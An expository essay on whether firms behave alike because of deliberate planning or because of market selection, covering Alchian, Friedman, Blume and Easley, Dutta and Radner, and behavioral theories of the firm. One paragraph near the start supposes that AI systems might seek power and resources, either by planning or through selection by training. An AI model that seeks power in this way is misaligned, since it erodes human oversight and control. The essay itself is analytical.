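# Selection and deliberate strategy as explanations of why organizations behave alike

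## What is the difference between a firm that plans and a firm that is selected?

Firms differ in what they sell, who owns them and what their founders wanted, yet many of them expand, lobby governments and take steps to stay in business. A steelmaker and a software company may both have a growth target and an office in Washington. An outside observer sees these but not how they came about, and several quite different histories could have produced them. Managers may have planned both, or firms without them may mostly have failed, so that the surviving firms are the ones that had them.

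Selection and deliberate strategy are two explanations of convergent behavior, which is the same behavior appearing in many organizations whose stated aims differ. Deliberate strategy is behavior that someone in the organization chose because they expected it to serve a goal. Selection is a change in a population that occurs because units with some trait survive or expand more than units without it. It can alter the typical firm even if no individual firm ever changes. Adaptation is change within an existing organization, whether its members plan the change, learn it or copy it. It differs from replacement, in which one firm dies and a different one takes its place. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson points out in *Understanding Organizational Evolution* that biologists use "adaptation" for changes in whole populations, including those that natural selection produces, while students of organizations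 usually mean a change in a single organization.

Researchers ask the same question about artificial intelligence because of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful, such as resources and continued existence. On this account, an AI system might seek power because it plans. The alternative explanation is selection, in which the systems that seek power might be the ones that training or the market leaves in use.

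### Profit, luck and the roads out of Chicago

In 1950 the American economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that economists could explain much of what firms do without assuming that anyone in them planned it well. He was responding to a dispute among economists. Textbooks held that firms choose the price and output that maximize profit, but when researchers asked businessmen how they set prices, many described a rule of thumb based on average cost. Some economists concluded that the theory was wrong, while others concluded that businessmen followed it without putting it in those terms. Alchian later called both positions irrelevant.

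His reasons for distrusting calculation may have come partly from his work on aircraft. In *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, the historian of economics Clément Levallois (2008) traces them to RAND, a research organization that worked mainly for the US Air Force. There the young economist tested the standard formula for forecasting the labor needed to build a plane. For a production run of 1,000 planes, the formula was off by 25 percent on average. If two designs differed in forecast cost by less than that, nobody had good grounds for calling one cheaper.

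The 1950 article makes the point general. When the future is uncertain, each action has a spread of possible outcomes, and the spreads of different actions overlap. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a new factory could bring anything from a loss of $20 million to a gain of $40 million, with an average of $10 million, while refitting the old one would bring between $2 million and $8 million. The factory earns more in some futures and the refit does in others, so a manager can't choose between them just by aiming to maximize profit. The manager can still prefer one spread to the other, but that depends on an attitude to risk. Alchian thought that going by the average dodged the problem, since the average leaves out how widely the outcomes vary. His argument allows that managers can choose sensibly, but they need some criterion beyond the wish for the highest profit.

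A firm can survive without maximizing profit. It can carry on if it takes in more than it spends, whatever the reasoning behind its decisions, but it eventually fails if it keeps making losses. To earn a profit, it may only need to do somewhat better than its actual competitors, even if all of them fall far short of the best possible performance. Milton Friedman soon drew a stronger conclusion from the same idea, that competition leaves firms that behave as if they maximized profit. The 1950 article claims only that success comes from among the actions firms actually tried, which may not include the best one.

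Alchian illustrated how much order can arise without foresight by imagining thousands of travelers leaving Chicago, each on a road picked at random. Only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that all the traffic will soon be there, because everyone else will have run out of fuel. The people still driving were lucky, though they may look farsighted. If the gasoline then moves to a different road, some of the stranded drivers can start again, and the pattern of traffic changes even though no driver has changed route. The prediction requires enough variety in the drivers' routes that someone takes the road with gasoline; otherwise, all traffic would soon stop.

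He therefore distinguished between adapting to an environment and being adopted by it. Drivers who learned where the gasoline was and turned toward it would have adapted. The drivers in the story did not do this; as he put it, "the environment has adopted them." In his business example, wages rise, and every businessman questioned says, truthfully, that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that already used less labor for each unit of capital now have lower costs than their rivals, and more of them survive. The average firm comes to use less labor, as the textbook predicts, but a survey of managers would miss the cause because none of them responded to the wage increase.

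The second half of Alchian's article brings purpose back in, which readers who know only the travelers can miss. Managers who cannot calculate the best action copy what successful firms have in common. Alchian used this to explain conventional markups and "proper" advertising budgets, which may be imitations of past success rather than mere custom. Some imitators copy badly, hit on something better by accident, and are then copied themselves. Managers also learn by trial and error, but he doubted that this would lead them to the best policy. To get there, they would have to be able to tell success from failure, and every step toward the best position would have to improve on the last. He compared the manager to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but might have to go down before it could reach the top of the mound. In a changing environment,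 managers cannot even compare one trial with the next, because conditions have changed between them.

In Alchian's theory, imitation, innovation and positive profits play the roles that heredity, mutation and natural selection play in biology. The economist Edith Penrose objected to this comparison in 1952. She argued that firms contain people with intentions, and that a theory without the businessman's striving for profit omits a main cause of what it is meant to explain. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, shows that she also had a political worry: talk of natural selection could make the growth of big companies seem inevitable and draw attention away from human decisions and public policy. (Late in life she took a kinder view of evolutionary economics.) Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on the biological analogy, which he had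 added after readers of a draft suggested it.

Alchian had a fair answer to the objection about intention, since he had never denied that firms act with intention. Penrose and later critics also noticed a different gap in his theory, which is harder to close. Selection can make a trait more common only if the trait lasts. If firms change their practices every year, we can learn little from the failure of this year's badly run firms about how next year's survivors will behave. The travelers in Alchian's example stay on their roads, but his article does not explain why a firm would keep its practices.

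### Four explanations of one Washington office

If a manufacturer has survived for fifty years and has an office in Washington, most people would first suppose that somebody planned the office. On that account, the managers saw a tariff bill or a safety rule coming, judged that a few lobbyists would cost less than the rule, and rented the space. If so, someone at the time expected the office to pay, and the managers would probably close it if they stopped expecting that.

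Selection would explain the same office without any such expectation. Suppose 30 of 100 manufacturers have Washington offices for various reasons, such as an owner's interest in politics or wish to employ a nephew. Over the next few decades 50 of the firms fail, only 5 of which had an office. Of the 50 survivors, 25 have one, so the share has risen from 30 to 50 percent even though no firm has opened an office. This explanation requires that the office, or something that went along with it, helped firms survive, whatever the owners' reasons for having one.

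The office may also be there because other firms had one. A new chief executive may arrive from a competitor and set up what he was used to, consultants may recommend it, or the board may feel that a serious company ought to be represented in the capital. *The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen 2004) notes that practices also sometimes spread through outside pressure, when a third organization, such as the state or an employers' association, lays down a rule. A firm can imitate others without anyone having worked out what the office is for, which planning requires, and without any firm having failed for lack of one, which selection among firms requires.

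The remaining explanation is chance. Perhaps the firm opened the office on a whim and would have lasted fifty years without it, and the firms that died had offices just as often. Chance is easy to confuse with selection because the travelers in the Chicago story pick their roads at random. But only one road has gasoline, which makes the outcome predictable. If every road had gasoline, or if breakdowns were equally common on all of them, survival would depend only on luck. A firm's long survival does not rule out chance. Alchian used a coin-tossing game to show that some players last a very long time without any skill.

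Part of the conflict between planning and selection disappears once we separate the question of why a particular firm has an office from the question of why offices are common among surviving firms. The philosopher Joeri Witteveen gives an example in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* (2019). Rose only dates men with blue eyes. Her taste explains why all her partners have blue eyes, but not why Thom, her current partner, has them, since he had them before they met. Similarly, the failure of firms without offices can explain why half the survivors have one, even if the nephew is the reason any particular firm has one.

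Jonathan Birch's *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (2012) disputes so sharp a line. It argues that past selection can help to explain the traits of an individual organism, and that the usual argument against this relies on too strict a test, which counts something as a cause of an outcome only if changing it would have brought about the alternative. Birch imagines a traveler stuck in London because leaves are blocking the line there and the drivers in Paris are on strike. Neither clearing the leaves nor ending the strike would be enough to get him to Paris, yet the leaves and the strike both help to explain why he is stuck. The dispute is about organisms, which inherit their traits from parents. Selection can more easily help to explain an individual firm's traits, since the firm may have copied its office from the survivors. Even then, we could not learn why offices are common from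 the minutes of one board meeting, or what the board was thinking from a table of survival rates.

### What selection can act on

Selection can also act on units other than whole firms. Hodgson and Knudsen define it broadly, as a process in which a set of things is followed by a later set whose members resemble some of the earlier ones, and how common each kind is in the later set depends on how its properties fared in their environment. The later set may be only part of the earlier one, as when some firms go bankrupt or a shopper picks apples from a stall. It may also contain new copies, as when one firm adopts another's way of working.

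The second possibility matters most for routines, the regular patterns of action that an organization repeats without deciding on them each time. A routine is a capacity to act in a certain way, so a factory's routines still exist on Sunday, when nobody is there. Routines partly fill the gap in the 1950 theory because they give a firm something that lasts from year to year. They can also spread or die out while every firm survives, because employees and consultants take popular routines to other firms, and unused routines decay as people leave and forget.

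Inside a company, product lines compete for money and staff. *Intel Corporation's Internal Ecology of Strategy Making (Abridged)* (Burgelman and Christensen, 2015) describes this competition at the chipmaker Intel as it expanded from memory chips into microprocessors. Managers are selected too. If a board tends to promote people who have enlarged their departments, then after some years the firm will be run by people who like to expand. Investors are also selected, since those who invest badly have less money to invest next time.

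The same event can count as selection at one level and adaptation at another. A company that shuts a failing division and expands a profitable one adapts by selecting among its divisions. When a hundred firms copy a lobbying routine, each firm adapts, while the routine is selected over the alternatives. An argument over whether "selection" explains some behavior cannot be resolved until both sides say what is being selected.

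We should therefore expect mixtures of the four explanations. Selection may favor firms that plan. Hodgson argues that even where firms find it hard to change, small differences in their ability to do so may decide which of them survive. If that is right, the survivors really do plan, and selection explains why so many firms have managers who make plans. How far it is right depends on how much established organizations can change. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman thought the pressures against change were strong enough to justify models built on competition and selection instead.

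Firms that plan copy practices that have survived selection. Over a third of American retail sales go through chains, and most successful chains expand by imposing a single template on every new outlet. Headquarters managers choose to do this deliberately, but Hodgson suggests that exact copying became widespread through trial and error, and through the failure of firms whose policies worked less well. A manager who adopts it today need not know why it works.

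One firm's plan can also be another firm's selection pressure. In *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1994) distinguishes processes in which a filter removes whatever does not fit from processes in which each part adjusts to its neighbors. He adds that the adjustments of some can become a filter for others. Suppose the largest manufacturers, each acting on a careful plan, persuade Congress to adopt a safety standard that their own factories already meet. Smaller rivals with nobody in Washington to oppose it may then go out of business. If they do, Washington offices become more common among the remaining firms, partly because some managers planned well and partly because firms that never had an office closed.

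## Does a competitive market weed out firms and traders that do not maximize?

Alchian concluded only that the survivors did better than their actual rivals. In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman used selection to defend the textbook assumption that firms maximize profit. He granted that businessmen do not solve the equations in economics textbooks, and compared firms to the leaves on a tree. Leaves grow better in sunlight, so they are densest where the sun falls, as if each had worked out the best position. Similarly, he argued, a firm whose decisions happen to agree with profit maximization will prosper and have money to expand, whatever the reasons for those decisions, while a firm whose decisions do not will lose money and can last only if outsiders keep paying for it. Friedman thought economists could assume maximization because it "summarizes appropriately the conditions for survival."

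The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley gave the name "market selection hypothesis" to the idea that competition removes firms that do not maximize profit and traders whose beliefs are wrong. Elsewhere they call it an old Chicago School argument that is often wrongly credited to Friedman. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley 2002) separates two claims within the hypothesis. The first is that firms that do not maximize disappear. The second is that long-run prices and quantities are those of a textbook market in which every firm maximizes. An economist who uses the textbook model to predict the effects of a tax needs the second claim, which could be false even if only maximizers survive.

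The American economist Sidney Winter objected in 1964 that Friedman's argument, like Alchian's, did not explain why a successful firm would keep its practices. Profits also spread a way of doing business only if the firm spends them on expansion. To make the argument precise, Winter built a model in 1971 in which firms innovate, grow and die. His later work with Richard Nelson includes a case in which Friedman's conclusion holds. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that prices in that case never change and all firms have access to the same technology, so one way of doing business always earns the most. But prices do change when firms grow. A rule that is profitable while steel is scarce may lose money once the firms that follow it have expanded and made steel plentiful. Nelson and Winter noticed this difficulty themselves.

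Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 to the way Friedman used the argument. If selection is the reason for believing that firms maximize, he wrote, economists should build selection into their models rather than assume maximization, which selection produces only in certain circumstances.

### Firms that grow out of their own earnings

Blume and Easley did what Koopmans had asked for. In their 2002 model, each firm has one owner, who spends part of the firm's revenue on consumption and uses the rest to buy inputs for the next period. Firms cannot borrow or sell shares, so they can grow only by reinvesting what they earn. Some firms maximize profit with the money they have, and others follow different rules.

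The claim about survival holds in this model if the owners are equally patient. If one firm then regularly earns a higher return on each dollar than another, the weaker firm's share of all capital shrinks toward zero. Economists measure patience by a discount factor, the weight a person gives to satisfaction one period from now relative to satisfaction today. More patient owners reinvest more, so a firm with lower returns can outgrow one that maximizes. Suppose a maximizing firm turns each dollar into $1.10, but its owner reinvests only 90 percent of the revenue. Its capital shrinks by 1 percent each period. A rival that turns each dollar into only $1.08, but whose owner reinvests 95 percent, grows by 2.6 percent and eventually has nearly all the capital. A badly run firm can also last if nobody else makes its product, because the price rises without limit as its output falls toward zero.

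The claim about outcomes can fail even when every firm maximizes. In one of their examples, two firms buy the same input. Firm 1 uses it mostly to make good x and firm 2 mostly to make good y, and consumers want the two goods together, like printers and ink. If firm 1 has too much capital, it makes too much x, the price of x collapses and the firm takes a loss. Firm 2 earns a large profit on the scarce y, which makes it too big in the next period.

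These swings die away if consumers are willing enough to replace one good with the other. The elasticity of substitution must be above about 0.4, meaning that a 10 percent change in the relative price changes the ratio in which people buy the goods by more than about 4 percent. Below that, the market never settles. At an elasticity of 0.25, for example, firm 1 would have about 53 percent of the capital in the textbook outcome. If it starts with 60 percent, its share in the model goes to 40 percent, then 81, then 33. At lower elasticities, its share can move chaotically.

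Inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones. In an example with four firms, firm 4 makes 0.3 units of x and 0.7 of y from each unit of input. If 30 percent of that input went to firm 1 and 70 percent to firm 2, they would together make more of both goods, 0.335 units of x and 0.73 of y. A suitable combination of firms 1 and 2 also beats firm 3. Yet only firms 3 and 4 survive if consumers are unwilling enough to substitute one good for the other. Firms 3 and 4 produce a more even mix of the two goods, so swings in relative prices probably hurt them less, and nobody divides the capital sensibly between firms 1 and 2. If firms 1 and 2 merged, they would drive out the others. But an entrepreneur who brought firm 1's technology into a market with only firms 3 and 4 could start with a third of all capital and still lose it.

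In the version of the model with a capital market, outside investors solve this problem if they all have correct expectations. They foresee the losses of badly run firms and never fund them, so outcomes match the textbook from the start and there are no such firms for selection to remove. Selection matters only if some investors are wrong, and then a firm's survival depends on whether the investors who favor it keep their wealth.

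A competitive market may well fail to weed out a wasteful firm, because the investors who mistakenly fund it can keep their wealth. Blume and Easley imagine a mistaken investor who always puts 87.5 percent of his money into firm 1 and the rest into a wasteful firm, which makes only 80 percent of what firm 2 makes from the same input. A better-informed investor expects textbook prices and divides his money between firms 1 and 2. His expectations would be correct if he owned all the wealth, but the mistaken investor's money shifts prices. The better-informed investor therefore puts too little into firm 1, which raises its return, and the mistaken investor profits because most of his money is there. The better-informed investor takes over only if he starts with more than about 99.94 percent of the wealth. Otherwise the wasteful firm keeps receiving money indefinitely.

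Blume and Easley chose the better-informed investor's rule for dividing his money to produce this result, and with other rules he would win. The example therefore proves that mistaken investors can last, but not that they usually do. An investor who could foresee returns no matter what others did would also win in examples like this. But he would have to know everyone else's mistakes, and they think it unreasonable to assume that a market contains such a person.

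### Why a firm that maximizes dividends goes bankrupt

Earnings in those models involve no luck. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) studies firms whose earnings vary randomly, and finds that even the claim about survival can fail. Each firm in the model has a stock of capital, which we can think of as cash. Earnings add to the stock, payouts reduce it, and the firm goes bankrupt when the stock reaches zero.

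Dutta and Radner define such a firm's profit as the expected sum of all future payments to its owners, with later payments discounted at the rate of interest. They use this definition because a firm that maximized its expected earnings would never pay its owners anything, since every dollar it pays out brings bankruptcy closer.

When the firm has little cash, an extra dollar in reserve is worth more than a dollar to the owners because it may save the firm. Each further dollar adds less protection as the reserve grows, while the owners still lose by waiting for their money. At some level, called the barrier, a dollar inside the firm is worth the same as a dollar paid out. The best policy is to pay out nothing when the reserve is below the barrier and to pay out any excess at once when it is above.

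The reserve therefore never rises above the barrier, and each time it gets there, a run of losses may empty it before it returns. If the chance of this were 2 percent each time, the firm would have less than a 2 percent chance of surviving 200 times. Given unlimited time, it is certain to fail, and Dutta and Radner prove that the expected time to failure is finite.

A firm that always pays out less than its average earnings has a chance of surviving forever, because its reserve can grow without limit. If it earns *m* a year on average, pays out a constant *w* that is less than *m*, starts with cash of *y*, and has earnings with variance *s*, then

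chance of surviving forever = 1 − exp(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*).

Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and starts with $10 million. If it pays out $800,000 a year, it has a 63 percent chance of never failing. If it pays out $500,000, the chance is 92 percent. The maximizing firm eventually goes bankrupt, but its policy is still best for its owners, because they prefer to have the money sooner.

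Friedman might have replied that nobody would finance the more cautious firm. That depends on how much investors can demand. Suppose a firm could return $1.50 in present value for each dollar invested if it maximized, but the market requires only $1.20. The entrepreneur can attract investors and still keep some of the difference in the firm as a reserve. Dutta and Radner show that some firms have this freedom if firms differ enough in their potential productivity, or if none of the starting capital goes to unrecoverable costs. The freedom disappears if equally excellent firms can absorb all the investors' money, as they could if anyone could copy the best firm instantly and without limit. Then only maximizers receive money, and all of them eventually fail.

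If new firms of both kinds keep arriving, the share of maximizers among the living firms tends to zero, though this may take a very long time. Suppose 100 maximizers start each year and last 50 years on average, so that about 5,000 exist at any time. If one firm that will never fail also starts each year, such firms would need 5,000 years to become as numerous as the maximizers. Takeovers might also interfere, since a firm with large cash reserves attracts buyers. Dutta and Radner accept that the threat of a takeover could limit these reserves, but they doubt it would eliminate them when takeovers are expensive.

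### Doing harm to a rival

The firms discussed so far do not try to influence the price, but a firm that can do so may survive by hurting its competitors. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, calls it spite when a firm gives up some of its own profit to reduce its rivals' profits by more. Such a firm is less likely to survive than if it had maximized profit, but more likely to survive than its maximizing rivals.

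In a simple example, two firms sell the same good and have no costs. If they produce *q*₁ and *q*₂, the price is 12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂. When firm 2 produces 4, firm 1 earns (8 − *q*₁)*q*₁, which is highest at an output of 4. The same is true for firm 2 when firm 1 produces 4, so two maximizers each produce 4 and earn 16. Economists call this the Cournot outcome. The table shows what happens when firm 1 departs from it.

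| Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Price | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns | Firm 1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If firm 1 produces 5, its own profit falls by 1 and its rival's falls by 4. Its profit lead is largest when it produces 6, whatever firm 2 produces. The lead is (12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂)(*q*₁ − *q*₂), which equals (12*q*₁ − *q*₁²) − (12*q*₂ − *q*₂²). Firm 1 controls only the first bracket of the second expression, which is highest when *q*₁ is 6. A rival that keeps maximizing its own profit would cut its output to 3 and earn 9, half of what firm 1 then earns. If both firms try to stay ahead, both produce 6, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

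Firms can reach the same outcome without intending to harm their rivals. Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1997 that they need only copy whichever firm earned the most and occasionally experiment. Suppose two firms each produce 4 units and one tries 5. It earns 15 while the other earns 12, so the other copies it, and each then earns only 10. If one now tries 6, it earns 6 while its rival earns 5, and the rival copies it again. Once both produce 6, a firm that goes back to 5 raises the price to 1, but it earns 5 while its rival earns 6, so the rival doesn't copy it.

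A price of zero equals the cost of production, as the textbook predicts for perfect competition. So the market can reach the textbook price even though neither firm maximizes profit, and it can also miss the textbook outcome when all firms do. But spite helps a firm survive only if survival depends on doing better than its rival. If each firm instead needed a profit of 10 to stay in business, both would survive at outputs of 4 and both would fail at outputs of 6. The spiteful firm must also be large enough to affect the price.

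### Betting against someone who is wrong

Economists have made the same argument about traders in financial markets. Paul Cootner wrote in 1964 that traders who forecast better than average would accumulate wealth, which would give their forecasts more weight and bring prices closer to true values. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys the attempts to prove this and explains the reasoning with a model that works like bets on a coin.

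Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. Ann knows this, but Ben thinks the chance is 50 percent. Before each toss they can buy one security that pays a dollar on heads and another that pays a dollar on tails. Both have logarithmic utility, so a 10 percent rise in consumption is worth the same to them whether they are rich or poor. Such traders consume a fixed fraction of their wealth and divide the rest according to their beliefs, so Ann puts 60 percent of her investment on heads and Ben puts 50 percent.

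The price of each security is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. If they are equally rich, heads costs 55 cents and tails costs 45. Heads multiplies Ann's investment by 0.60/0.55 and Ben's by 0.50/0.55, while tails multiplies hers by 0.40/0.45 and his by 0.50/0.45. Since heads comes up more often, Ann tends to gain on Ben. The logarithm of the ratio of her wealth to his rises on average by

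0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.0201

per toss. This number is the relative entropy of Ben's beliefs, a measure of how far they are from the true chances. It is zero only for correct beliefs. If Ann and Ben are equally patient, her wealth relative to his typically doubles about every 34 tosses, and the price of heads approaches 60 cents. Luck can hide this for some time. If they start with equal wealth, Ben still has about an 18 percent chance of being ahead after 100 tosses.

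Patience changes the result, as it does for firms. Blume and Easley combine it with accuracy in a survival index:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − relative entropy of beliefs.

A trader whose index is lower than another's sees their consumption shrink toward zero. Suppose Ann has a discount factor of 0.96 and Ben has one of 0.99. Her index is ln 0.96 − 0, or about −0.0408, and his is ln 0.99 − 0.0201, or about −0.0302. Ben outlasts Ann, although he is wrong about the coin, because he saves more of his wealth. The price of heads approaches 50 cents and stays wrong. Ann would need a discount factor above about 0.970 to outlast him.

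Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 that if traders are equally patient and some have correct expectations, only those with correct expectations survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a much wider class of economies with complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible event. In these economies, a trader's attitude to risk does not affect survival as long as the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits.

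In their 1992 work, they had studied rules for saving and investing, whether or not the rules came from maximizing anything. If all traders save at the same rate, the winning rule is to bet in proportion to the true probabilities, because this gives the highest expected growth in the logarithm of wealth. A rational trader whose preferences lead her to invest differently can lose everything to someone who follows the winning rule by habit. So even where selection favors correct beliefs, it need not favor every kind of rational behavior.

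### How traders with wrong beliefs survive

J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued in 1990 and 1991 that noise traders, who trade on worthless information, might not disappear. Their 1990 model shows that such traders can earn higher expected returns than better-informed ones because they take more risk. But a high expected return does not ensure survival. A repeated bet that is equally likely to multiply a trader's wealth by 1.6 or by 0.5 has an expected gain of 5 percent a round. Yet one win and one loss leave her with only 80 percent of what she started with, so if she keeps betting everything, she will almost certainly lose nearly all her wealth.

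The 1991 paper accepts that any single noise trader probably ends this way, but argues that a lucky few grow rich enough to raise the whole group's share of wealth. Blume and Easley reject this argument. In a group of a million bettors, a few long winning runs may keep the average rising for a while. But the runs needed become longer and rarer while the number of bettors stays the same, so eventually no one is that lucky. They also object that prices in the 1991 model are set outside it, so the better-informed traders cannot profit from the noise traders' mistakes.

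Luck can matter more if there are infinitely many kinds of trader. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari 2019) describes a market where events depend on draws from an urn that starts with one red ball and one white one. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same color. Skilled traders see the urn's contents before each draw, so they know the exact chances. Each unskilled trader has a fixed belief about the chance of red, and together their beliefs cover every value between zero and one. The proportion of red balls gradually settles at a level nobody could have predicted, but which matches the fixed belief of some unskilled traders.

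If traders are not very averse to risk, the unskilled save more as a group, because each expects high returns if her forecast is right. The skilled traders' share of consumption then falls toward zero, but prices still come to reflect the true probabilities. Massari also cites models in which mistaken traders lose all their wealth but still affect prices. Survival of the best forecasters is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for correct prices.

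A simpler reason wrong beliefs can survive is that nobody can bet against them. Blume and Easley describe two equally patient traders who start with the same wealth and can buy only one asset. The asset always doubles their investment, but one trader expects it to triple. Given their preferences, the optimist saves more. By the tenth period, the trader with correct beliefs has less than 3 percent of their combined wealth. If another security let her bet that the asset would only double, she could take the optimist's money.

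If the economy's resources grow without limit, survival also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to each trader. In 2020, Jaroslav Borovička relaxed a standard assumption that ties people's dislike of risk to their willingness to move consumption from one year to another. When the two can vary separately, traders with wrong beliefs can survive alongside accurate ones, or even displace them. An optimist may hold more risky assets and earn their extra return. A trader who has become poor may also expect high returns on her investments and so save more.

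*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang 2026) models a market in which two kinds of trader can both survive because they help each other. Impulsive traders create pricing errors from which disciplined traders profit, and disciplined traders make the market safer and cheaper for impulsive ones. In a numerical example, the market settles at 37.5 percent disciplined traders. If each kind mainly harms the other, the market can move toward either kind, depending on the starting mix. The model assumes these benefits and harms, whereas Blume and Easley derive each trader's gains from the trades themselves.

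### Learning well enough to lose everything

Traders can also learn from experience, and *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares two ways of doing so. A Bayesian starts with a list of possible probabilities for each event, weights each one, and adjusts the weights as events occur. A no-regret learner needs no such list. Her regret is how much larger the logarithm of her wealth would be if she had always used the fixed investment rule that turned out best in hindsight. Computer scientists have designed rules under which regret grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, so average regret per round approaches zero.

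Survival, however, depends on total regret compared with a rival's. In this model, the logarithm of the ratio of two traders' wealth changes by exactly the difference between their regrets. If a learner's regret exceeds her rival's by ln *T* after *T* rounds, her wealth relative to the rival's has fallen to 1/*T* of its starting value. After 1,000 rounds, her relative wealth is a thousandth of what it was, although the difference in average regret is only about 0.007 per round. A Bayesian whose finite list includes the true chances has total regret that stays bounded on average, and so takes the no-regret learner's entire share of the market in the long run.

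The Bayesian's advantage depends on the true probability being among those he considers. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and the Bayesian considers only 50 and 75 percent. He becomes convinced of 50 percent, the closer of the two in relative entropy, and then loses about 0.02 per toss on the logarithmic scale compared with someone who knows the truth. After 1,000 tosses he has lost about 20, while ln 1,000 is only about 7, so the no-regret learner takes his wealth. Easley and colleagues show that even small random errors in how a Bayesian adjusts the weights can have the same effect. Which way of learning survives therefore depends on what the competitors know.

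### When each result holds

| Result | Conditions under which it holds | What can overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing firms outlast others (Blume and Easley) | Earnings involve no luck, firms grow only out of earnings, and owners are equally patient | A less patient owner of the better firm, or mistaken outside investors |
| The long run matches the textbook (Blume and Easley) | Only maximizers survive and capital shares settle down, or all investors have correct expectations from the start | Goods that consumers are unwilling to substitute for each other, combined with no outside finance |
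| Maximizing firms almost all disappear (Dutta and Radner) | Earnings are random, firms can go bankrupt, returns to size decline, and some cautious firms find finance | Instant and unlimited copying of the best firm, which leaves cautious firms without finance |
| Spiteful firms outlast maximizers (Schaffer) | Firms can move the price, and survival depends on relative profit | Many small firms, or survival that requires a fixed level of profit |
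| Traders with correct beliefs outlast others (Sandroni; Blume and Easley) | Finitely many, equally patient traders with standard preferences can bet on every event, and total resources stay within limits | Differences in patience, missing securities, unlimited growth, or different preferences |
| A no-regret learner loses its whole share (Easley and colleagues) | The true chances stay the same, and a rival Bayesian has them on a finite list and updates without error | A list that omits the truth, or errors in updating |

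## How do firms decide if they do not maximize?

The survival theorems compare firms that follow different rules, but they do not explain where a firm gets its rules or why it keeps them. Researchers who studied how people in companies make decisions offered an answer, and two economists later built it into a theory of competition.

### Settling for an acceptable price

The American social scientist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), listed what the "economic man" of traditional theory needs: extensive knowledge of his surroundings, stable preferences, and enough skill at calculation to find the best action open to him. Simon doubted that real people come close to this. In his example, a house seller who wants the best possible price would have to estimate what every future buyer might offer and weigh this against the cost of waiting. A seller who would accept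 $15,000 only has to compare each offer with that figure.

In Simon's account, firms satisfice, which means they take the first option that meets a set standard and search further only when results fall below it. This standard, called an aspiration level, tends to rise when good options are easy to find and to fall when they are not.

The seller often does not know how future offers are likely to vary, so he cannot calculate the best moment to stop. That makes it hard to argue, as an economist might, that he is still maximizing because waiting for a better offer has a cost. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, adds that people usually have to discover or invent their options before they can compare them. Since they cannot search forever, Winter thinks some form of satisficing is unavoidable.

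Richard Cyert and James March, who worked with Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, applied these ideas to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a company as a coalition of groups that want different things and bargain over them. The sales department may want many varieties in stock, while the factory wants long runs of a single product. The groups rarely resolve such conflicts completely. They agree on separate targets for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit, and a growth target may simply be what the sales department won in the bargaining. Managers attend to different targets at different times.

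Targets also change with experience. In Cyert and March's theory, a firm's new target depends on its old one, its own recent results and the results of comparable firms. Suppose these have weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent. If a firm aimed for a 10 percent return and earned 6 percent while its competitors earned 8, its next target is

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 8.4 percent.

When a firm misses a target, its managers search for a remedy. They look first near the symptom and for remedies close to what they already do, so if sales fall, they start with the sales department. If that fails, they search more widely. They stop when results meet the target again, which can happen partly because the target has fallen.

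Cyert and March tested their approach in one department of a large store. For standard items, the buyer divided the cost by 0.6 and rounded the result to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost $3 sold for $4.95. A computer program that followed the buyer's rules predicted 188 of 197 prices to the penny. This is strong evidence of how the buyer set prices, but it does not show whether other prices would have earned more. Winter points out that even managers who care a great deal about profit may be wise to leave daily operations to such rules, because they have more important things to do.

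In his Nobel lecture, Simon complained that prominent economists, including Friedman, had treated this kind of research as outside economics. Cyert and March had made that easier by concentrating on the individual firm and not modeling what would happen to an industry full of such firms.

### A year in Nelson and Winter's economy

Winter's work on Friedman's argument, by contrast, dealt with whole industries, but he mostly gave the firms in them whatever rules made the analysis convenient. Reviewing Cyert and March's book in 1964 led him to ask what would happen if firms in an evolutionary model followed realistic rules. He and Richard Nelson developed the idea in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their theory, firms keep their routines from year to year and find new ones by searching. Profitable firms can invest more, so their routines become more common.

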